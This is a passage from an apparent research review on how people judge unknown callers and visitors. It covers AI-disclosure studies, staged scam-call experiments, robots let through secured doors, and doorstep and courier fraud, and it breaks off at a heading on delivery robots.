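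In one study, bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did. When players knew they faced a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The prejudice persisted through fifty rounds of play. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

Both results are seven years old, and people have since become much more used to talking to AI. Luo and colleagues found that customers with earlier experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure.

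A much larger recent experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), found little resistance. Between March and June 2025, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision.

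Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, while 7% had technical trouble. Applicants assigned to the AI received job offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

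Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. That figure may slightly overstate their preference for it, because applicants who did not choose in time could get a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to decide. In a survey after the interviews, applicants found the AI less natural than a human, but only 3.3% of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human.

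The result is evidence against the idea that people will generally refuse to deal with an AI that says it is one. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because every AI interviewer disclosed what it was. The applicants had also applied to the firm and been invited to interview, so unlike a householder who gets an unexpected sales call, they knew who was behind the call and had a good reason to stay on the line.

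In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both people and AI agents to call borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI's synthetic voice was easy to recognise as not human. In one part of the study, the company randomly assigned overdue debts either to human callers throughout or to AI for the first four days of calls and humans after that.

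By the end of the AI's four days, the company had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money from the AI's group. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10, once people had taken over, and was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also slightly more likely to miss later payments. Human calls on weekends also brought in less at first, but that shortfall disappeared within days.

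The borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a person. But in the first conversation, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine may not feel binding.

Some of the gap probably comes from the software. The AI used in these 2021 and 2022 calls sorted everything a borrower said into seven categories and answered from a script. It also called less often than the human callers did. The lender never tested an AI that could pass for human, so we can't tell from the study whether borrowers disliked AI callers in general or only this one.

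Disclosure can hurt the caller without hurting the person called. A customer who buys less from a bot that identifies itself may be glad to have kept the money, and a borrower who feels less pressure may make fewer promises they can't keep. One purpose of disclosure is to make it easier to say no. The prisoner's dilemma result is more worrying, because players who cooperated more with a bot also tended to earn more, so those who distrusted it hurt themselves as well.

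Luo and colleagues found that companies could lose fewer sales by disclosing later, but this lets the bot make its case before the customer knows what it is. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether a society might knowingly let bots conceal that they are bots to improve cooperation, much as orchestras agreed to hear musicians from behind a screen. But the jury at an audition can see the screen, while a person who takes a sales call from a convincing bot has nothing to remind them that something is hidden. A society that let honest bots pass as human would also make it easier for scammers' bots to do so.

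### Genuine calls that people miss

Many people already refuse unknown callers by not picking up. In July 2020, when American health departments were trying to reach people exposed to Covid-19, the Pew Research Center found that only 19% of adults generally answered their mobile phone to an unknown number. Another 67% did not answer but would check for a voicemail, and 14% did not answer and would ignore any voicemail.

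On those figures, a contact tracer who calls 100 people speaks to about 19 at the first attempt, and about 14 never learn why the tracer called. Most of the others get the message late, which matters when an infected person can pass on the virus within days. They can check the message safely only if the health department publishes its number where they can find it independently.

The response rate to Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, so a pollster had to try roughly 17 people for each interview, up from about 3. Fear of scams is only one possible reason, since people also dislike sales calls and have less patience for surveys. A hospital has a harder problem, because it can't call somebody else when it needs to give a particular patient a test result.

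Fear of fraud also keeps some older people away from help meant for them. Boutilier, Warner and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research*, studied a project in Nova Scotia that asked people aged 65 and over about their health and daily lives, then gave each of them a list of local services that might help. They interviewed 27 participants, whose average age was 77, and examined the minutes of 35 meetings with the project's partners. One local coordinator reported "a lot of fear" about fraud and thought it was probably hurting recruitment. One participant said she had been scammed once or twice before she knew anything about scammers.

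The project's staff were human, and they still had to work hard to reassure participants. They left several voicemails, gave their names, explained their connection to the project and said when they would call again. Participants liked this, but it only somewhat reduced their fear. It was also weak evidence that the callers were genuine, since a scammer can leave a polite voicemail and call back when promised.

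Boutilier and colleagues could not count how many people stayed away because of scams. They interviewed only people who had taken part, and the coordinators also blamed resentment of government and a shortage of local newspapers. Only four of about 50 people left their contact details after one presentation, even though it was given in person. Their account makes it plausible that fear of fraud keeps older people from useful services, but it doesn't show how often.

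### Whether better identification would solve the problem

Supporters of stricter rules can accept that refusal causes all these harms and still see them as a reason for stricter rules. People ignore the contact tracer because they can't tell the tracer from a scammer, so the remedy is to give them a way to tell the two apart. Asking people to trust unknown callers more would help scammers at least as much as health departments.

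This reply is convincing for large organisations. A hospital, polling company or national courier makes enough calls to justify paying for a verified name, which recipients would see before deciding whether to pick up. Boutilier and colleagues themselves recommend giving people a local number to ring or a letter from an organisation they know. The job interviews also fit the reply, since applicants who knew which firm was calling rarely objected to an AI.

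Identification works less well for private callers. A restaurant that sees a verified name learns that a real person is behind the agent, but learns little about whether that person will turn up. The restaurant needs some protection against false bookings, such as a deposit or a text message that the diner has to answer. With either of these, it can take the booking without knowing who the diner is.

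Identification also can't help people who use an agent to avoid being identified, such as the tenant with the damp flat. Even if a trusted intermediary kept the tenant's name secret, the tenant would have to believe that the landlord could never get it.

Some people object to dealing with a machine even when they know whom it represents. The Chinese borrowers already owed money to the lender whose AI was calling, yet they treated its calls as less binding than a person's. A better credential would not have changed that. If a clinic hangs up on every synthetic voice, a deaf patient who uses one to call doesn't get an appointment, even if the patient's name has been verified.

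Finally, South Korean carriers do not yet have a settled way to verify what a customer has delegated to an agent, and the people whom refusal shuts out need to make their calls now. In the meantime, carriers could text the number on file and ask the account holder to approve the agent's request. A deaf customer could answer a text, unlike SK Telecom's return call.

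## How people decide whether to trust unknown callers

Each of the five views depends partly on how people respond to unexpected calls. Surveys show how often people answer unknown numbers, and researchers who staged scam calls have recorded what people do after they answer.

### Who answers an unknown number

Few people in Britain have a fixed rule about answering unknown numbers, according to Ofcom's *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024), a survey of 2,128 adults for the country's communications regulator. Among mobile users who look at the number before they answer, 8% said they always pick up when they don't recognise it, 20% usually, 29% sometimes, 30% rarely and 12% never.

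Americans seem warier. In the Pew Research Center survey from the time of contact tracing, only about one in five generally answered calls from unknown numbers. When YouGov compared countries, 13% of Americans said they often answered such calls, compared with 32% of people in India. Older people were the most cautious, with 34% of those aged 55 and over never answering, compared with 19% of 18- to 24-year-olds.

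People decide largely by looking at the number on the screen. In Britain, 83% of mobile users always or usually do this before answering, although 82% of phone users know that scammers can fake a mobile number. Withheld numbers put people off more than unfamiliar ones, with 43% very unlikely to answer a withheld number, compared with 28% for a British mobile number they don't recognise. An honest caller who withholds their number is therefore less likely to be answered than a scammer who displays a fake British mobile number.

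People are this cautious largely because scam calls are so common. Commsrisk, a trade publication, reports a Pew survey of 9,397 American adults in which 31% said they got a scam call every day and 68% said they got at least one a week. But people who screen calls can miss ones that matter. According to ConsumerAffairs, the privacy company Cloaked found that 66% of Americans had missed an important call while screening unknown numbers. Cloaked has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figure doesn't distinguish people who missed one call from people who miss them every week.

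### What people do once they have answered

Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented an agency called the "US Retirement Protection Task Force" to see how people would respond to a scam (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). In late 2021, they used its name to contact 644 older people around Chicago. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing and were nearly 86 on average. The team sent them two letters, emailed the 223 who had given an email address, and had a human agent try to telephone each person twice. The agent said there was unusual activity on the person's Social Security and Medicare file, and the agency wanted to check whether they had authorised it.

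The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- 441 people (68.5%) neither answered the calls nor rang the agency.
- 97 people (15.1%) spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave nothing away. They asked what the agency was, for example, or refused to let the agent record the call.
- 106 people (16.4%) engaged without scepticism or gave the agent information.

Most of the people who came to no harm had not answered a call. Of the 186 who did answer, 94 (51%) were in the unsceptical group. The researchers can't say how many of the 441 who didn't answer had decided to ignore the agency and how many were out. Some may have responded through the agency's website, which received 246 visits, but the team could identify only 20 of the visitors.

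The 51% counted as unsceptical includes people who would not have lost money, such as someone who told the agent "No, I haven't changed my address" in answer to a question a genuine fraud department might ask. Nearly three-quarters of the unsceptical group gave some personal information. Close to 5% of all participants, or about 15% of those who spoke to the agent, gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which is a better measure of how many people a thief could have exploited.

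Seventeen people rang the number printed in the agency's own letter or email, and 12 of them (71%) were unsceptical. Yu and colleagues suggest that people who ring in are more vulnerable. With so few callers, though, a gap as large as that between 71% and 51% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The people who rang had also already taken the message seriously enough to respond, so the result doesn't show that ringing made anyone more trusting. Still, ringing a number that the scammer supplied clearly did not protect most of them. It was also harder than usual to check independently, because the agency didn't exist and nobody could have had an old letter from it. A careful recipient would have had to ring Social Security or Medicare.

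The sceptics did better than the other two groups on a test of financial knowledge, and 4% of them had dementia, compared with 14% in each of the other groups. The unsceptical group was the least aware of scams, even when the researchers left out everyone with dementia. They found no clear differences between the groups in age, loneliness or general trust in other people. This is some evidence against the idea that scammers succeed mainly with the lonely or the gullible, at least among people of this age.

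### Which details of a call persuade people

A telephone scam combines a story, a voice and a number on a screen, so one successful call can't show which of them worked. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues varied these details one or two at a time. In March 2017 their automatic dialler rang 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University, 300 for each of ten versions of a scam. A recording told listeners a story and asked them to press 1, and a second recording asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only whether the person pressed any digits. It then revealed that the call was an experiment and asked whether the person had believed the scam.

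The researchers counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered something and did not afterwards say that the call had failed to convince them.

| Story | Number or name displayed | Voice | Possibly tricked, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lawsuit | Washington number | Synthetic, male | 2 (0.7%) |
| Tax lawsuit | Toll-free number | Synthetic, male | 12 (4.0%) |
| Tax lawsuit | Local number | Synthetic, male | 6 (2.0%) |
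| Tax lawsuit | Washington number | Synthetic, female | 10 (3.3%) |
| Tax lawsuit | Washington number | Human, American accent | 6 (2.0%) |
| Tax lawsuit | Washington number | Human, Indian accent | 3 (1.0%) |
| Unclaimed tax return | Washington number | Synthetic, male | 1 (0.3%) |
| Employer withholding pay | Local number | Synthetic, male | 21 (7.0%) |
| Employer withholding pay | Local number and department name | Synthetic, male | 31 (10.3%) |
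| Employer paying a bonus | Local number | Synthetic, male | 18 (6.0%) |

These rates are low partly because most calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 148 then entered at least one digit.

The caller's story mattered most. Two workplace versions tricked 39 people out of 600, while two tax versions tricked 3 out of 600. This slightly overstates the effect of the story, because the workplace calls also displayed a local number and the tax calls displayed a Washington one. When both displayed a local number, the tax call tricked 6 people out of 300, while the call about an employer withholding pay tricked 21, more than three times as many.

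People's recorded explanations suggest why. Most of those who rejected the tax calls said that the tax authority doesn't ring people like this, or that they already knew about the scam. News reports and official warnings had publicised tax scams widely. People who believed the workplace calls gave more varied reasons. For example, four wanted their pay or bonus, and two trusted the call because it came to their work phone.

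The effect of the displayed department name is harder to interpret. The university's telephone office added "W-2 Administration" to the internal directory, after the American form that reports an employee's wages and taxes. With the name displayed, 10.3% of people were tricked, compared with 7.0% without it. Tu and colleagues say in the paper's abstract that a spoofed caller ID had a significant effect, but their table of statistical tests lists this difference as not significant. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of nearly eight percentage points. A familiar name may well help a scammer, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

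A human voice tricked 6 people and a synthetic voice tricked 2. The difference was not statistically significant, but with such small numbers the test could easily have missed a real one. Synthetic voices have also improved greatly since 2017. Among the other changes, only the toll-free number had a significant effect after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

People also drew opposite conclusions from the same displayed phone number. Three recipients of the workplace calls said they had believed the call partly because they thought the number belonged to the university. Three others refused because they noticed that it didn't. Only two people in the experiment said they would never enter a Social Security number on an incoming call. Two others disbelieved the workplace call because they thought a real payroll office would have asked for the complete Social Security number,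 so a scammer who asked for more might have convinced them.

### What people will give away

In both of these experiments, the caller asked everyone for the same few digits. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson had callers ask for six kinds of information. They recruited students at the University of California, Irvine, with a $15 gift card and warned them that a scam call would come within three months. Human callers rang from a real campus number, claimed to work for the registrar, the parking office or the computing department, and gave a pretext, such as that someone had hacked the registration system.

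Of the 234 students who joined, 48 never answered in five attempts. Among the other 186 students, 58 (31.2%) gave what the caller asked for, even though all 186 had agreed to be deceived. The proportion depended heavily on the request.

| Information requested | Students asked | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 33 (75%) |
| Postal address | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Computer's IP address | 18 | 4 (22%) |
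| Car's number plate | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Social Security number | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0 (0%) |

More than half of the successful calls obtained only an email address, which anyone could usually find in the campus directory. By the cost rule, many of these students made no serious mistake. Without the email requests, the compliance rate falls to 25 out of 142, or 18%. These students were not ready to tell a stranger everything, although a caller could still misuse an address, particularly to sound well informed in a later call.

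The office that callers claimed to represent also seems to have mattered. Callers claiming to be from the registrar succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 35% for the computing department and 6% for the parking office. Only 62% of the students who got a parking call had the use of a car, so the story made no sense for many of them. The parking callers also never asked for an email or postal address, which were the easiest details to get. When Harris and colleagues adjusted for what each caller requested, the registrar and computing department callers still did better, but only three parking calls succeeded, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

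The students' reluctance to give a Social Security number is encouraging for people who would judge callers by what they ask for, but a scammer may do better by asking for slightly less than people have learned to protect. Only one of 58 students gave the whole number, while about 15% of the older people who spoke to the fake agency gave the last four digits. The groups differ too much for an exact comparison, since the students were young and expected a scam. But two of the Arizona staff said they had believed the call because the caller asked for only four digits. Tu and colleagues point out that thieves can use those four digits for fraud and can sometimes infer the rest of the number.

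People who notice that something is wrong don't always refuse either. One of the students asked the caller again why he needed the IP address, and then gave it to him. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) showed 701 American adults a letter announcing that they had won $500,000 and had to ring an "activation number" to claim it. 75% judged the letter to be a scam and 43% were willing to ring, so at least 18% were willing to ring even though they thought it was a scam.

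Some participants may have thought a phone call was harmless and that they could stop before losing anything. They were also only saying what they would do. Of the 369 participants who remembered receiving a similar offer in real life, 14% said they had responded. Still, better detection alone may not be enough, because a person can recognise a probable scam and decide that the prize is worth a call.

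### What victims and targets report

In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three in ten American adults said that scammers had taken money or personal information from them. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes this survey and another by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance. In the Gallup survey, about one adult in ten said that a scammer had tricked them or someone in their household in the previous year into losing money or giving access to a financial account. Nearly half of these people said the loss was more than $500.

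About seven in ten Americans aged 60 and over report hearing from a suspected scammer every day, compared with 58% of all adults. This doesn't mean they are more likely to give in to any one attempt. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment loses money to fraud each year, and the risk is probably higher for those with dementia.

Yu and colleagues cite the FTC's finding that the telephone is both the most common and the most effective method for scammers who target older people. Harris and colleagues quote figures from 2017 showing that nearly 70% of the frauds reported to the FTC came by phone and only 9% by email. Those figures are old, and they count reports rather than money lost. In Hong Kong, about 50% of recent cases with older victims involved online scams and 40% involved phone scams, according to Lam, Lau and colleagues (2026),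 in *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*.

The team also held group discussions with 142 Hong Kong residents aged 55 or over, many of whom described what had made them end a call. One caller claimed to be a participant's son but did not speak Shanghainese, which the son always spoke with his parent. Another kept calling a woman "mom" when she had no son. Several callers told the person to guess who was speaking, hoping to hear a relative's name they could use. When a caller told one participant they had won a lucky draw, the participant asked why the organisers needed an identity card number if they already had the entry.

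In each of these cases the recipient compared the call with something the scammer didn't know. Listening to the voice was less reliable. One man thought a caller sounded very much like his son and passed the phone to his wife, who thought so too. Others checked the story independently by ringing their children. One woman rang her younger son, who rang his brother abroad and found him safe.

Victims of slower frauds may not have such definite evidence. Thomson-DeVeaux interviewed Adam Pratter, who sent money to someone on a dating app who claimed to be on military deployment and unable to buy food. Pratter realised it was a scam only when the requests kept coming.

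### Why surveys and staged calls give different answers

In 2021, 2% of British adults said they had followed the instructions in a suspicious message or call during the previous few months, according to DJS Research's *Approximately 45 million UK adults report receiving a suspicious message* (2021). In the staged calls, the share of people who complied ranged from 3.7% to 31%, partly because Tu and colleagues divided by every phone they dialled, including those that went to voicemail, while Harris and colleagues left out students who never answered.

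Surveys also miss victims. A person who read four digits to a fake agency may never learn it was fake, or may not connect the call with a loan that a thief takes out months later. Others forget, or are too ashamed to tell anyone. Yu and colleagues add that older people may fear losing their independence if their families think they can't manage money. Most fraud surveys leave out the very old and people with cognitive impairment, who may be at the greatest risk.

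Participants in the Chicago experiment had also answered a survey question about past fraud. Of those who engaged without scepticism, 6.7% said they had been victims, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics. The difference could be chance, or people who recognise scams may remember them better, or a bad experience may make people careful. In any of these cases, a survey would have been a poor guide to who would trust the agent.

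Official reports miss even more. Many victims in Gallup's survey did not report the fraud because they didn't expect reporting it to help them get their money back. In Britain, 21% of people who received a suspicious live call on a mobile reported it, compared with only 12% on landlines. Estimates of the total loss therefore vary widely. For 2022, Yu and colleagues give $1.5 billion, based on older Americans' reports to the FTC, while Lam and colleagues cite $3.1 billion for Americans over 60. The campaign group AARP puts the annual cost of fraud by strangers against older Americans above $8 billion.

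Surveys that ask about scam attempts can overcount them. The 58% who said they hear from scammers every day were counting contacts they suspected, and nobody checked whether they were right. Some were probably genuine messages from a bank or a pharmacy.

Staged calls don't rely on people to remember a scam or overcome their shame to report it, but they can't show how much money people would lose. None of the three teams asked for money. A real thief who obtained four digits would still have to get past a bank's other checks, and a victim might become suspicious at the next step. Some of the Arizona staff also said they had entered false digits.

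The staged scams, however, were gentler than real ones. The agent in Chicago didn't pressure people and named an agency that nobody had heard of. Arizona State's personnel department refused to let the researchers use its name. In California, Harris and colleagues posed only as campus offices because federal law forbids impersonating government officials. A criminal who claims to be from the real Social Security office and threatens to stop a pension would probably succeed more often.

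None of the teams made genuine calls for comparison, which is the most important omission for choosing between the five views. The 97 sceptics in Chicago might have been just as suspicious of a real Medicare employee. If so, they protected themselves by distrusting everyone, and the experiment can't show how well they could tell honest callers from dishonest ones.

### How well the usual cues track fraud

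Ofcom asked 1,220 people what had made them suspicious after they answered a genuine-looking call. The most common answer, given by 49%, was that the voice sounded recorded, and 30% said it didn't sound human. People also mentioned the way the caller talked (39%), a request for personal information (37%) and details that didn't match what they already knew (32%). Only 16% mentioned urgency, although Ofcom advises people to watch for it and says a genuine caller will always give them time.

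A cue is useful if scammers show it much more often than honest callers do. Suppose that 10 of every 100 unexpected calls are scams, and that 6 of those 10 use a recorded or synthetic voice. If 30 of the 90 honest calls also use one, for appointment reminders for example, then 6 of the 36 calls with such a voice are scams, or 17%. Now suppose that 5 of the scam calls ask for a card number but only 2 of the honest ones do. Then 5 of the 7 calls that ask for a card number are scams, or 71%. Hanging up on every artificial voice would stop one more scam than refusing to give card numbers, but would also turn away 30 honest callers instead of 2.

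The real proportions are unknown, but the voice is likely to become a less reliable cue as more honest businesses use AI agents and synthetic voices become harder to recognise. An unfamiliar accent is no better a cue, although two of the Arizona staff gave it as a reason for disbelieving a call.

A familiar story is also a poor guide to whether a caller can be trusted. The Arizona staff were right to reject the tax calls, but largely because they had heard about that scam, and this knowledge gave them little protection against a payroll story that nobody had warned them about. The parcel's owner in the delivery call is similarly vulnerable, because a scammer who rings enough people will reach some who really are waiting for a parcel.

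Accurate personal details are only slightly better evidence that a caller is genuine. The callers in California knew each student's name, and one of their scripts named a course the student was supposedly registered for. A scammer could get similar details from a leaked customer database. Private family knowledge, such as the language a son speaks at home, is harder to get, but a customer can't use it to recognise a courier.

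The caller's request is a better cue, because a scammer eventually has to ask for something valuable. People do respond to it. The students, for example, protected their Social Security and licence numbers. The cue fails when the scammer asks for only part of a number or collects a few harmless-looking details at a time.

Among Ofcom's respondents who had received a suspicious live call on a mobile, 36% had tried to check whether the number was real, for instance by searching for it online. A search can turn up other people's complaints about a number, but if a scammer has spoofed a bank's number, it will show that the number belongs to the bank, so it can't replace an independent check.

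## How people treat couriers, service staff and robots at the door

Unlike a telephone scammer, someone at the door can wear a uniform, show a staff card or carry a box of food, which seems to explain their visit. In two experiments at locked doors, people usually let in a robot that was carrying a delivery, even where staff had strict instructions to admit nobody.

### A robot outside a student residence

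*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested a small wheeled robot at the entrances of two Harvard student residences. The doors opened only with an authorised card, and signs told people not to let others follow them in. Less than a week before the study, Harvard had also emailed students about thieves who got in this way.

On evenings in March 2016, a hidden operator steered the robot and chose its words from a short script. As people approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If they ignored it, it added, "Please!" In a second version, the robot stood inside and asked to be let out. In a third, it posed as a delivery robot from Robot Grub, a company the researchers invented. It carried a box of cookies in a clear case with the company's name on it and said it was making a delivery.

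| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, as a food-delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own were much more likely to help the robot when it was disguised as a delivery robot. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 43% for the plain robot and from 55% to 89% for the delivery robot, but these ranges don't overlap. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while nobody who met the delivery robot gave that as a reason for helping or refusing. Once people could see a purpose, few seem to have wondered whether the robot had permission to enter, although the cookies were no evidence that anyone in the building had ordered them.

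Groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did. A group has more people who might open the door, but that seems to explain only part of the difference. If each member of a pair independently had a 19% chance of opening it, at least one would do so in only about 34% of pairs. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by each other's presence and kept their doubts to themselves. The researchers did not assign people to groups, so those who came home with friends may have differed in other ways.

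In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. In 13 of those 15, people helped it through the door anyway (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups), compared with 29 of the other 57 trials. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that fear made people more helpful. The interviews may also have exaggerated it. According to the paper, the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. Some helpers may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about their concerns. Any who thought of it at the door had a suspicion and didn't act on it, like the people who were willing to ring about a prize they believed was a scam.

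According to Harvard SEAS's *In automaton we trust*, only one of the 108 participants, a member of a group, asked whether the robot had card access ("Do you have swipe?"). The robot had no scripted answer, so it repeated its request, and the group let it in.

The researchers also asked people whether they thought the robot was acting on its own or under someone's control. Their answers had no clear relation to whether they had helped, which is weak evidence that knowing a visitor is autonomous wouldn't by itself make people careful.

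These results come from one campus and one harmless-looking machine, at a time when hardly anyone had met a robot at their front door. Some people helped the robot because it was a novelty, including a woman who said she let it in only to get a video for Snapchat. The experiment didn't include a human stranger making the same request, so it can't show whether people trust robots more than they trust each other.

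### Staff who had been told to admit nobody

Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tested whether people would let a robot into the secured area of a building in Ghent, where staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. They used Pepper, a robot with a head, arms and large eyes, which an operator controlled and spoke through. In about 20 encounters, people let it in 40% of the time and ignored it 40%, and four members of staff challenged it and refused.

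The team later sent Pepper back around lunchtime with a pizza, and staff let it in every time in about a dozen encounters. The pizza gave the robot an obvious job and occupied its hands, so holding the door was ordinary politeness. Some staff may already have known the robot, and the team did not randomly assign people to the two versions. Even so, the result agrees with Harvard's and comes from a workplace where employees knew the rule.

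Humans can get through doors this way too. Booth and colleagues cite an American government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts in 1999, when airport security was less strict. In an experiment by the researcher Jan-Willem Bullée, 59% of university employees handed their keys to a stranger who asked for them, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017). Some handed over all their keys, including those to their home and car. Beforehand, 97% of the employees interviewed had said they would never do this, so surveys of how people would treat a stranger at the door are a poor guide to what they do.

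### Burglars who pose as workers

British police call it "distraction burglary" when someone tricks their way into a home to steal. Most of these burglars work in pairs. One burglar might claim there is a problem with the water supply and keep the householder in the kitchen while the other searches the bedroom. They have often left the area before the victim notices anything is missing.

Lister, Wall and Bryan (2004), in *Evaluation of the Leeds Distraction Burglary Initiative*, analysed 3,498 such incidents that police in West Yorkshire recorded between 2000 and 2003:

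- 31.1% involved a false utility worker, such as a meter reader.
- 16.6% involved a false tradesperson, such as a roofer or gardener.
- 12.8% involved a false public servant, such as a council or police officer.
- 7.9% involved another false worker, a group that includes people collecting or delivering goods.
- 31.7% involved no official role at all. The burglar might ask for a glass of water, for example, or say they had lost something.

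The average victim was 77. Lister and colleagues also cite research that found a minority of victims had seen through the story but let the burglar in anyway.

Police records miss most distraction burglaries. Thornton, Hatton and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Older Person's Awareness and Experience of Doorstep Crime*, surveyed 3,403 people aged 60 and over in Britain by telephone. In the previous year, 3.3% had been the target of a possible distraction burglary and 1.1% had lost property to one. Scaled up, that is about 130,000 successful burglaries a year, while police forces in England and Wales had been recording fewer than 20,000. This rough estimate rests on fewer than 40 victims. The survey suggests that about one attempt in three succeeded, but the real share was probably lower, because a householder who sends a false meter reader away may never learn the visitor was a burglar.

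Recorded cases of distraction burglary have since become rarer. By 2020 they made up about 1% of burglaries in England and Wales, according to Laycock's *Distraction burglary during a pandemic*. The disguises have changed less. Ramsey's *How to protect yourself against doorstep scams* reports a survey from Ring, which sells video doorbells, in which scammers at the door most often posed as energy company staff or contractors.

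### Couriers who collect for a fraudster

In courier fraud, the deception happens by telephone and the visitor only collects the proceeds. The caller claims to be from the police or a bank and says that the victim's account is at risk, or that detectives need help with an investigation. The caller then tells the victim to withdraw cash, buy gold or get a bank card ready, and sends a courier for it.

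The City of London Police received 1,891 reports of this in 2025, up from 1,721 the year before, with losses of more than £21 million. People aged 76 to 96 made 62% of the reports. The force puts the average loss at £15,311 per victim, but its totals work out at about £11,100 per report, perhaps because the average leaves out people who lost nothing.

Some fraudsters now book and pay for ordinary couriers remotely, so the person who collects a victim's money may not know what the job is for, according to BushidoToken's *UK Cybercrime Journal* (2026). A victim who asked for identification would see a real card from the courier company, and a call to that company would confirm the booking. The victim would still lose the money, because the courier is acting for the fraudster.

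The City of London Police says that a bank or police force will never send a courier to collect cards, cash or valuables. A householder who knows this can refuse on the basis of the request alone, without deciding whether the courier is genuine. Anyone in doubt can ring their bank on 159 to check independently what they have been told.

### Staff cards, passwords and delivery codes

A staff card is the most familiar doorstep check and one of the weakest. Avon and Somerset Police's *Prevent doorstep crime* warns that burglars may carry fake ones. A Leeds detective told Lister and colleagues that anyone could make one for two pence from a business-card machine at a motorway service station. The detective thought telling people to look for a card gave them "false confidence", because they stopped judging the person once they had seen it. Few householders know what a water company's card should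 look like, so for most of them the card is no better evidence than the visitor's word.

A project in Leeds tried to make the cards more useful. In 2002, twelve organisations, including six utility companies, agreed that their staff would hand over an enlarged card at the door, explain that the householder could ring the organisation to check it, and offer to come back when somebody else was at home. The project gave out more than 60,000 leaflets with the companies' telephone numbers, so that people didn't have to trust a number printed on the visitor's card.

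The scheme had no clear effect on crime. In Leeds, burglars posed as utility workers in an average of 12.5 recorded cases a month before it began and 11.5 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this was a weak test of whether checking works, because nobody supervised what staff did on doorsteps, some companies said the scheme had changed little, and the evaluation could not establish whether more people had phoned to check. Burglars could also switch to a story that needed no card, such as posing as tradespeople. The share who did so was higher after the project than before, which is consistent with switching but doesn't prove it.

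Laycock's summary of research on victims over 60 gives some indirect evidence that doorstep checks help. About 56% of the victims had let the burglar in, and in the other cases the burglar entered uninvited. Those who opened the door to the burglar had tended to make fewer doorstep checks before the crime. They also had fewer regular visitors, so loneliness or poor health might explain part of the difference. Knowing about this kind of crime was not enough to prevent it, since 68% of victims had heard of it beforehand.

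A password can work better than an ID card because a visitor can't copy it from a real employee's badge. The householder agrees a word with the company in advance, and anyone the company sends must say it before the door opens. Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, contains a question to ministers about promoting such a scheme at British Gas. Published evidence on how many households use these passwords, or how many burglaries they stop, is hard to find. The householder also has to register with the right company, which is reasonable for a gas supplier, but few people would do it with every courier that might bring them a parcel.

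Delivery codes usually help a courier confirm that a parcel has reached the right customer. The shop sends the customer a code, and the courier asks for it before handing over the parcel. The customer learns little about the courier, who hasn't had to prove anything. This could even help a thief, because someone used to reading out codes on the doorstep might read out one that their bank had just sent. To protect the customer, the courier would have to state part of the code first.

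Householders can avoid judging cards and codes by putting off the visit. Neighbourhood Alert advises people not to open the door to an unexpected caller they don't know, whatever uniform or card the caller has, and to ask business callers to return at an agreed time when someone else is there. This wastes one trip for a genuine meter reader, but caution at the door does more harm to people who depend on visitors. Organisations that worked with older people in Leeds worried that extra locks and procedures could keep out carers and firefighters.

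The Leeds project also set up a register of tradespeople whom it had checked for criminal convictions, insurance and references. A householder who needed a roofer could ring the register instead of having to assess one who turned up unasked. By April 2003 the register had passed on 3,800 requests for work, and customers said it made them feel safer, although its effect on burglary is unknown. It recruited only 60 firms. The most reputable firms already had plenty of customers, so they had the least to gain from joining to prove their quality, although according to the unravelling argument they should be the first to prove it.

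### Delivery robots

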